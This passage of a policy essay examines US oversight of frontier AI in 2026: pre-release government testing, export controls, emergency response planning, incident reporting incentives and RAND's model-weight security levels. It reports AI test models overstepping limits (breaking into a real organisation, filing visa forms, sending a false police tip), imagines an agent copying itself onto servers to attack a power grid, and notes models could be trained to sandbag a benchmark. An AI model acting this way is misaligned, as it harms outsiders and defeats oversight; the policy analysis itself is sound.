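Congress and presidents adopted many of these limits after the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate inquiry, found that the agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons. The Senate bill would also deny the director of national intelligence any police or subpoena powers, bar the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security from collecting information on US persons, and narrow the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. A director comparing OpenAI with DeepSeek might then have clear authority to study only DeepSeek.

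### Situational awareness without spying

Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which CNAS published in November 2025, say that the government needs "situational awareness". By this they mean the ability to detect and understand new AI capabilities and what these imply for security. They recommend that:

- the government make CAISI its lead agency on AI risks
- Congress give CAISI $59.2 million a year, compared with the $10–20 million it received in fiscal year 2025
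- Congress pass stronger protections for AI whistleblowers
- the White House science office prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing, in case voluntary cooperation fails.

The case for giving CAISI more money looks strong. Its British equivalent was due to receive $88 million in fiscal year 2026. The highest salary under the US government's AI evaluation budget was $164,000, while OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year.

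CAISI can also learn something about next year's Chinese models by testing this year's American ones before release. Egan and colleagues point out that once a frontier model has shown a capability, foreign, cheaper or openly available models have usually acquired it soon afterwards.

If companies stopped cooperating, the president might be able to use section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that allows the government to subpoena information from industry for national defence. Officials carried out 17 industrial assessments under it between 2018 and 2024. In October 2023 President Biden invoked the law to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Critics objected that he was using a defence law to regulate private business in peacetime, and Trump ended the reporting requirement in January 2025. Most of the act lapsed that September, and Congress had not renewed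 it when Egan and colleagues finished their report. They want officials to work out now whether this or another law would serve best, which is sensible because the government might otherwise discover during a crisis that no law was adequate.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides, but existing federal protections mostly cover people who report illegal acts. Anonymous employees also said that OpenAI's exit paperwork once made people give up rights to whistleblower compensation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to people who report a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger". The bill could lead to serious warnings, but it wouldn't keep the government informed of ordinary progress. If AI takes over most of the research at a careful, law-abiding company, an engineer there may have no wrongdoing or danger to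 report.

Fist and colleagues want CAISI to place staff inside frontier companies, where they would see that kind of progress and could follow research projects, internal use of models and attitudes to risk. This is probably the best of the options, though these staff would depend on the companies for access and might hope to work for them later. The Senate bill would also send intelligence employees to technology companies on fellowships, but mainly to learn skills for their own agencies.

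### Privacy and trade secrets

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to privacy and constitutional rights. Trump's memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the law allows the government to target a Chinese researcher abroad and collect that researcher's messages to American colleagues. Investigators may also suspect people because of where they were born, and American AI labs depend heavily on researchers from China. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in 2022 after complaints that it had suspected scientists on this basis.

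Leaving domestic work to CAISI answers part of this objection, because CAISI tests models and has no power to wiretap. Officials can also ask companies for totals, such as the share of computing power that goes to automated research, without seeing employees' or customers' messages. Neither measure protects Americans whose messages turn up in foreign intercepts. Protecting them requires strict limits on who can search the intercepts and for what purpose, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that would give many more analysts access.

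Companies have different worries. One is that disclosure can attract criticism, as it did when Anthropic revealed that in tests its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists, although other companies' models turned out to do the same. Another is legal liability. Egan and colleagues report that lawyers advised one developer against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers for this reason. A government that collected every lab's secrets would also be an attractive target for spies. In 2015 the US personnel office admitted that hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people.

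Fist and colleagues reply that frontier companies in both countries probably already know most of the general facts about how AI improves, so sharing them would reveal little. They argue that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial risk, and they would let companies give the most sensitive details only to the government. They may be right about the general facts, but Anthropic redacted material from METR's study, which suggests that at least one leading company thinks the details are worth protecting. Liability protection, which Egan and colleagues want the White House to explore, would remove one reason for companies to withhold information. Officials would still need to test the models themselves to check what the companies told them.

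## Government access to frontier models before release

The US government first got regular access to unreleased models through agreements with individual companies. CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under President Joe Biden, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

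Under the agreements announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and specialists from other agencies can take part, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little from a model that refuses to hack about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements did not give officials the power to stop a release.

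### Mythos and the postponed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its abilities alarmed President Trump's technology advisers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic and the administration at first tried to restrict access. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that AI experts soon realised other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would have them before long. Restricting one model could therefore delay attackers only briefly, which made it more urgent to get such models to defenders first.

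Trump was due to sign an executive order on government access to new models on 21 May, but he postponed it a few hours beforehand. He said he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. CyberScoop reported that the draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes 90 days as the maximum, and SiliconANGLE (2026) as the minimum. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks had reportedly objected to the order, and OpenAI had reportedly supported it.

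Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

### What the order sets up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't otherwise define. The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting White House advisers, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others at the Pentagon. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, helps design the process but isn't among those the director must consult.

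Earlier rules mostly used computing power as the threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the previous federal threshold as 10²⁶ operations in training and the European Union's as 10²⁵. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but a more efficient training method could put an equally capable model below the threshold. A hacking test measures the danger more directly, though a company can run it only once it has a model to test.

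The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to get models assessed, give the government access and choose who receives the models next.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company is developing a model called Heron. If it cooperated fully, the process would go like this:

1. The company asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. It can decline to ask. But the threshold is secret, so hightechir, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that asking is the only way to find out.
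2. The government tests Heron on the classified benchmark, and the NSA decides whether it is covered. The company can refuse to supply the model, or supply only the version with safeguards, which would make the test less informative.
3. If Heron is covered, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days. It can decline, or offer less time. The order doesn't say whether officials would get a copy of the model's weights or use Heron on the company's own computers.
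4. The company and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive Heron next, such as banks or power companies. The company can decline the government's suggestions and choose its own partners, or have none.
5. The partners use Heron to look for weaknesses in their systems, and can share what they find with a government clearinghouse. They can decline too.
6. The company releases Heron to the public. It doesn't need permission, and as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes, the order gives the government no veto.

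Under the order, the 30 days come before step 4, when the trusted partners get the model. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the order sets no time limit for the NSA's decision or for the partners' head start, so Heron could reach the public much more than 30 days after the company first contacted the government.

The clearinghouse in step 5, led by the Treasury, is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs. Without coordination, dozens of organisations with the same model might find the same flaw and overwhelm the software's maintainers with duplicate reports. But a central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to spies, including American ones. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA but doesn't specify what happens if the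 NSA would rather exploit a flaw than have it repaired.

### What happened after the signing

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said the department had told it to suspend access for anyone who wasn't a US national, and the company turned the models off for everyone. The government never published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with the government on security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

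The executive order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. This doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, so a company can take part in a voluntary review and still face compulsory export controls.

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer, though OpenAI said only that it had told the government who the partners were.

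| Model | What the government did | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Imposed export controls from 12 to 30 June | Nobody could use them for about two and a half weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch on 26 June and approved a broad one on 8 July | The general public got it 13 days later than OpenAI had planned |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release in July | No delay that Google mentioned |

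All of this happened before the framework was due on 1 August, so it shows more about how the government improvised than about how the finished process works. The White House met that deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the administration wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

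The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders couldn't tell about it, including which models it covers and whether companies can still share models with foreign governments. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. The framework may be why, but the companies could also have had reasons of their own.

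Companies also delay models without being asked. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic did this in November to improve its protections against unauthorised hacking.

### Would the process reveal AGI?

A model approaching AGI would probably cross the threshold, because models that are very good at programming tend to be good at hacking too. Mitre's million top programmers, for instance, would surely include some excellent hackers. But officials couldn't conclude that a model was AGI because it had crossed the threshold, since a specialised hacking model could do so while being poor at almost everything else. Unless the NSA keeps raising the threshold, every new frontier model will soon cross it, and the label will no longer distinguish between them.

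A cyber test could also miss other dangers. It wouldn't measure whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological virus, run a factory or design a better AI. It also wouldn't reliably show what many models can do together. De Mooy argues that danger increasingly comes from systems of agents that share tools and data, which tests of single models don't capture. The autumn cyberattacks support this, because ARTEX did a lot of damage with cheap Chinese models that might not have looked alarming if tested individually.

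CAISI's agreements are broader, covering capabilities and risks related to national security generally. Its testers could therefore look for signs of AGI even if the NSA's benchmark didn't test for them, which is a good reason to keep both.

Models that a company uses only internally are a bigger problem. The order's 30-day period ends on the date the company plans to give the model to trusted partners, so it never begins if the company has no such plans. The company could ask about a model still under development, but the order gives it little reason to. A company whose AI was automating most of its research could therefore follow the process without telling the government about the model doing that research.

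Even a model that the company plans to release may reach officials late. If the company used Heron internally for six months before giving it to partners, officials would first get access after five months. If the company's internal models improved at the pace METR has measured for public ones, its newest model by then would handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as Heron could.

Internal models can harm outsiders before anyone plans to release them. One of the models that broke into a real organisation during Anthropic's tests was an unreleased research model. It would make more sense to begin government review when a company starts relying on a model for its own research or first gives it hacking tasks.

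### Should the criteria be secret?

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because companies that knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly and avoid being covered. Publishing the test might also reveal which kinds of attack the NSA finds difficult, or flaws it knows about. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, agrees that some details should stay classified but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. If outsiders can't check the process, people may suspect that a company won approval through political connections, or lost it for lack of them.

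De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with the government's classified assessment methods. A company could look up the encryption key length or processor speed that triggered the rules. A score on a secret test would mean little to outsiders, but officials could describe the abilities that matter, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in common software without human help.

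The case for keeping the rest of the framework secret is much weaker, because the order doesn't classify it. A White House official told Axios only that the government doesn't need to "broadcast" everything unclassified. Publishing a deadline for the NSA's decision, or the rules for choosing trusted partners, would do little to help hackers.

By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models in August, with no published criteria for joining them. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access before an election while denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that the administration has done anything like this. But the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court when the Commerce Department restricted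 the company's models, so even a well-founded restriction could look like retaliation.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argue that secrecy favours the largest companies because officials left most smaller and open-source developers out of the early briefings. Startups that haven't seen the rules can't easily plan for them.

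The government has also become less open about its existing tests. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the office, recently renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to the White House. Supporters think this could bring it more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften findings the industry dislikes.

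Outside assessors could check the NSA's work without exposing the benchmark. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody is well placed to catch its mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Because the government funds them, though, they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

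### Is voluntary review too weak?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that "secret, voluntary rules" can't regulate such an important technology. The government would most want to examine a company with something to hide, but such a company can decline at every step. The order would not penalize Heron's developer for going ahead on its own.

Conner makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the process is voluntary "in name only" because the government has shown what it might do to companies that displease it. Both complaints can be right, because companies differ in how much they could lose by staying out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts and getting early access to other developers' models. OpenAI would care about that,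 and about export controls. A small developer that gives its models away and sells nothing to the government might not, and a Chinese developer is beyond the framework's reach.

The White House says it wants companies to share powerful hacking models so that the government can strengthen the country's defences. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote when Trump signed the order, calling such oversight government overreach, according to Fortune (2026). It also had little choice but to make the framework voluntary, since a president can't create a licensing system by executive order without authority from Congress. A voluntary scheme could start within months, and officials can revise it as models improve.

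Trump's worry about China explains the shorter review period better than it explains making the review voluntary. If the American lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimates, a 30-day wait is between a ninth and a sixth of it, and as with Amodei's proposed wait, the lead would actually shrink by less than that. A compulsory 30-day review would therefore do little damage to the lead if officials finished on time.

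De Mooy suggests that a model's release should go ahead by default when the time runs out, unless the government cites a law that lets it continue the restriction and explains why. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict dangerous models temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Together these proposals would address much of both complaints, because companies couldn't simply decline and officials couldn't hold up a model indefinitely without giving a reason.

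For now, the administration has added more promises from AI companies. Six companies that signed a voluntary safety accord in September have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also would not help if a developer that had not signed it skipped the review and posted its model's weights online, and export controls would then come too late.

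## Emergency coordination between government and AI developers

Pre-release review covers models that a company plans to provide to others. An emergency could start with a model already in use, or with one that nobody outside the company knows about. Suppose that engineers at an American AI company discover that one of their agents has copied itself onto rented servers in three countries and is trying to get into a power company's network. Once they have detected the problem, someone has to notify the government, assess what is happening, decide what to do, contain the agent and help the victims recover.

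An emergency response would involve the AI company, its cloud providers and at least half a dozen federal agencies. In November 2025, Egan and colleagues urged the government to prepare playbooks for such emergencies, as RAND's players also wanted. The playbooks would list the powers each agency could use and the decision makers to alert. Some agencies may already have been writing such plans, but Egan and colleagues wanted a single coordinated process.

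### Detection

The developer would probably find out about an emergency first, because it holds the records of what its models do, but it might not do so quickly. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its test break-ins, and SecurityWeek reports that staff came across the missed records only while gathering material for METR. The company might have taken even longer without an outside investigation.

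The power company might also be the first to notice the attack, but it would see only an intruder and might be unable to tell whether an AI was behind it. Egan and colleagues warn that early signs of danger could go unrecognised for this reason.

One proposal is for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define an "AI incident" in its response playbooks. The definition would distinguish attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger infrastructure or national security. This would help officials guess how cooperative a developer will be. A company whose model has been stolen is a victim and will probably want the FBI's help, but a company whose agent is attacking a power grid may be liable for the damage and may want its lawyers to speak to officials before its engineers do.

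### Notification

Federal law places no general duty on AI developers to report a model that misbehaves. A 2022 law directed CISA to make infrastructure operators report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that duty falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Its definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, so an agent's mere attempt to enter a network might not count.

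Companies in many industries share warnings voluntarily through information sharing and analysis centres. The AI Action Plan directed the Department of Homeland Security to set one up for AI threats to infrastructure. Egan and colleagues want AI developers to join it because these developers have little experience of working with government or of how fragile infrastructure can be.

Companies will share less information if regulators or plaintiffs can use it against them. A 2015 law protected companies from this, but it lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it when Egan and colleagues finished their report a month later. Even a short lapse could matter if an emergency occurred during it.

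### Assessment

Officials would then need to know how many copies of the agent exist, whether they are still running, and whether a person is directing them. CAISSI (formerly CAISI) could help work out what the agent can do, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as a "tiny" division without a permanent leader. The NSA could look for the agent's traffic abroad, while CISA and the FBI worked with the power company.

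CISA's existing playbooks set out how federal agencies should identify and contain a cyber incident and repair the damage. The agency also held two AI exercises in 2024. The June exercise included the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, as well as observers from four allied countries. The exercises led to a guide, published in January 2025, on voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. AI agents have improved so much since then that CISA should test the guide again. Egan and colleagues also suggest testing AI companies' readiness for national security emergencies, much as regulators stress test banks.

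### What could the government order a developer to do?

The president would make the largest decisions, probably on the advice of the National Security Council. Egan and colleagues want a standing group on AI, led jointly by the council and the White House science office, to coordinate the agencies and report to Congress every three months. A well-informed Congress can act quickly. In March 2020 it negotiated and passed the main pandemic relief law in slightly over a week. But that would be much too slow to respond to the agent in the example, so officials would have to rely on powers they already had.

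| Power | What it could make a developer do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Nothing directly. A declaration lets the president use more than 130 powers in other laws. | The developer's duties depend on those other laws. |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders ahead of other customers' and answer questions about its models. | It gives no clear power to shut a model down. Most of it lapsed in September 2025. |
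| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Stop dealing with particular foreign people or companies. | The emergency must come wholly or substantially from abroad. |
| Export controls | Cut off foreign users. | They don't directly stop Americans from using a model at home. |
| CISA emergency directives | Secure or disconnect systems it runs for a civilian agency. | They don't bind private companies otherwise, or cover military and intelligence systems. |
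| Expedited rules | Obey a new rule without the usual notice and comment period. | The agency needs an existing law to base the rule on, and a court may reject its reasons for hurrying. |

These powers suit some emergencies much better than others. If Chinese hackers had released the agent, the president could declare an emergency under the economic powers act and block dealings with the companies hosting it. If the agent had escaped from a data centre in Texas, the foreign part of the emergency might be too small for the act to apply. The government's legal options therefore depend partly on who is responsible, the question that divided the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game.

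The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop. Officials used it during the pandemic to prioritise orders for medical equipment. A government lawyer might argue that the president's power to allocate facilities extends to data centres, but using that power to halt a training run would be new, and the company could sue. Egan and colleagues think the act fits AI emergencies best in narrow cases that directly involve the defence industry.

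CISA can move quickly within its limits. In 2024 it gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product with a critical flaw. Private companies often follow such directives voluntarily, and the NSA can order similar measures for national security systems.

In the Friday example, the government might not need to compel the company, because it would also want to stop its agent. Compulsion would matter more if the company denied that there was an emergency, or if stopping the agent meant cutting off millions of paying customers. The government has shown that it can force a shutdown indirectly. When the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. That worked quickly, but it was crude, and officials can't count on every company responding the same way.

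### Containment and recovery

The company would first stop every copy of the agent it controlled and cancel the passwords and keys the agent could use. Cloud companies could suspend the accounts that rented the servers it ran on. If copies had reached other people's computers, the FBI could ask a judge for permission to remove them remotely. The FBI got such permission in April 2021 to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software. Unlike those tools, an agent might move while the FBI waited for the judge.

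American warrants don't apply to servers abroad, so Egan and colleagues want the government to agree with both allies and adversaries on how to respond to AI incidents, starting with talks among Chinese and American officials, academics and companies. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention on nuclear accident assistance after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It would be better to reach an AI agreement before an accident, since a Chinese official who gets an unexpected call about an American AI agent on Chinese servers may suspect an attack.

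Once the power company's systems were working again, somebody would have to find out what went wrong. The closest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from federal agencies and technology companies. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into US government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gave the wrong cause for the breach in a blog post that September. The board investigated it and in April 2024 blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company.

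The Cyber Safety Review Board completed only three major investigations. Its members were part-time, and it couldn't force companies to give it information, which became a problem when it investigated Chinese intrusions at telephone companies. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and the power to subpoena companies. In return, the companies would get some protection from liability.

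This seems a good idea, but the new board would have to work faster. The Microsoft report came out about 11 months after the breach. AI is improving so quickly that a report that took as long might describe a kind of system developers no longer used. The board could publish early findings within weeks and address blame later.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies agreed to monitor the safety of their models, hire outside auditors, adopt technical safety controls and have an independent committee of the board review compliance, but they set no dates and accepted no penalties.

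Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary self-policing, while Trump has called it "morally binding". Microsoft is not among the six, though it has a testing agreement with CAISSI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among the other members.

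The Super Intelligence Force is senior enough that it could get agencies to cooperate quickly in an emergency. But it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so any order to a company would have to come from an agency with the legal power to issue it.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber and infrastructure risks, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael took on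 the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems.

The members did not discuss new laws or rules. A few days later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

### Twenty visa applications

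The task force received its first case before it had a charter. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not hacked anything. Separately, Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

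Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the agents filed the incomplete applications after practice environments failed to load. If so, faulty test environments contributed to this case, as they did to the summer break-ins. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that models also tried to use property maps and other government services without authorisation or payment. Anthropic has since turned off some live web access in its tests and increased oversight.

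The task force responded on 9 October with a statement to all AI companies, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces in full. The task force required companies to report incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. It said this was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Its leaders didn't name a penalty or a law that created the duty. The accord is a doubtful source for the duty, since none of its four commitments is a promise to report incidents.

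The case is more informative about detection than about notification. Anthropic found the applications in late September, more than four months after the first one and at least several weeks after the last. It told the State Department about one or two weeks later. Even if it had called within an hour of finding them, the government would have learned of the May application more than four months late. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the department had noticed the applications itself.

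A week or two may be reasonable for a company checking old records of harmless forms, but it would be far too long if an agent was still running, as in the Friday example. A sensible rule would require a call within hours if a model might still be active outside the company, even if the cause was still unknown, and allow more time for incidents that had clearly ended. The task force demands immediate disclosure without making this distinction, and companies that took the demand literally could overwhelm officials with reports of trivial mistakes.

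### From warnings to incentives

The October statement also gave companies a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic had come forward itself, and the government publicly called what its models had done "fraudulent". A company that cared only about its own interests would report an incident if

R < q × P,

where R is the cost of reporting, q is the chance that the incident would otherwise come out, and P is the extra cost of being caught hiding it. The developer often has the only full record, so q may be small. If it is 10 percent, the cost of being caught has to be more than ten times the cost of reporting.

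The October warning was an attempt to raise P, but it stated no penalty, so it probably didn't raise P much. In mid-November the task force tried to lower R. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, to encourage them to report critical incidents. Officials feared that the existing standards for regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing information.

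This should help somewhat, though the advice can't stop a state attorney general or an injured person from suing. It could also let a careless company escape punishment by reporting its carelessness. American aviation has a useful compromise. Pilots can avoid a penalty for many kinds of unintentional violation if they report them promptly, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The task force could similarly protect prompt reports of unintended behaviour, while leaving agencies free to act against a company that ignored repeated warnings.

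Auditors could raise q if they had access to the records of internal tests. On 3 December the six companies agreed to form safety monitoring teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Stan reports that they would have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January and aim to hold their first board reviews by then.

### What is still voluntary

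The accord and its dates remain voluntary, as do the audits, joint exercises and government testing of models. A company that hasn't signed the accord has made none of the promises in it. Reporting is also voluntary at the federal level, despite the October statement, unless another law covers the incident. In November, Michael was still working with the companies on a standard way of reporting, so a developer with an emergency in early December may have had to decide for itself what to report and how.

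Ferguson's presence on the task force could make the promises easier to enforce, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. It has long done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. The White House has published the December commitments, and the commission might have a case against a company that falsely told customers an outside auditor was checking its models. The commission would find it harder to use the same law against a company that had made no promises or reports.

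Waiting until February for a plan is also risky because an emergency could come first. Without waiting for the science advisers, Clayton's group could publish a 24-hour telephone number and a one-page list of what to report, and correct them later if needed.

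## Protecting and directing frontier development as a security asset

Emergency planning mostly leaves AI companies to run themselves until something goes wrong. A government that sees frontier AI as a national security asset may want a larger role. It could help companies guard their models, use its buying power to set terms, or take charge of development itself.

### Securitization

International relations scholars call this kind of shift securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of the state, or of something else people value. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would have blocked or slowed. For example, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, a little over six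 weeks after September 11.

Securitization theory offers no test of whether a threat is real. A government can securitize an imaginary danger or neglect a real one. Wæver was wary of securitization even for real dangers, because it cuts debate short. It makes sense to ask which normal limits an AI proposal would remove and how much it would improve safety.

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy already calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows AI down (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*).

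### Five levels of protection for model weights

The least intrusive proposals would protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explained why thieves would want them. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra, a leading model at the time, but someone who stole such a model could run it for less than a cent per thousand words, with nobody monitoring how they used it.

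RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, logins with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
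| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers, which can each run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

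If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer of security, two layers would stop 75 percent of attempts and eight would stop 99.6 percent. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, and they may not be, since a corrupt administrator might be able to open several at once.

### What a leading state could do

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. They lead a task force, founded in March 2025, that is trying to make SL5 practical for AI companies.

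A spy agency might begin such an operation by bribing or blackmailing an engineer, or by getting its own agent hired. It could also tamper with equipment before delivery, or use software flaws that nobody else knew about. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a USB cable RAND found on sale for $180 that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Once inside, the attacker could wait, since most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

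Estimates of how much the theft would cost can be misleading, because a state that has already found the flaws and recruited the hackers can attack one more target at relatively little extra cost.

Model weights have one feature that helps defenders, which is their size. Copying takes

time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave.

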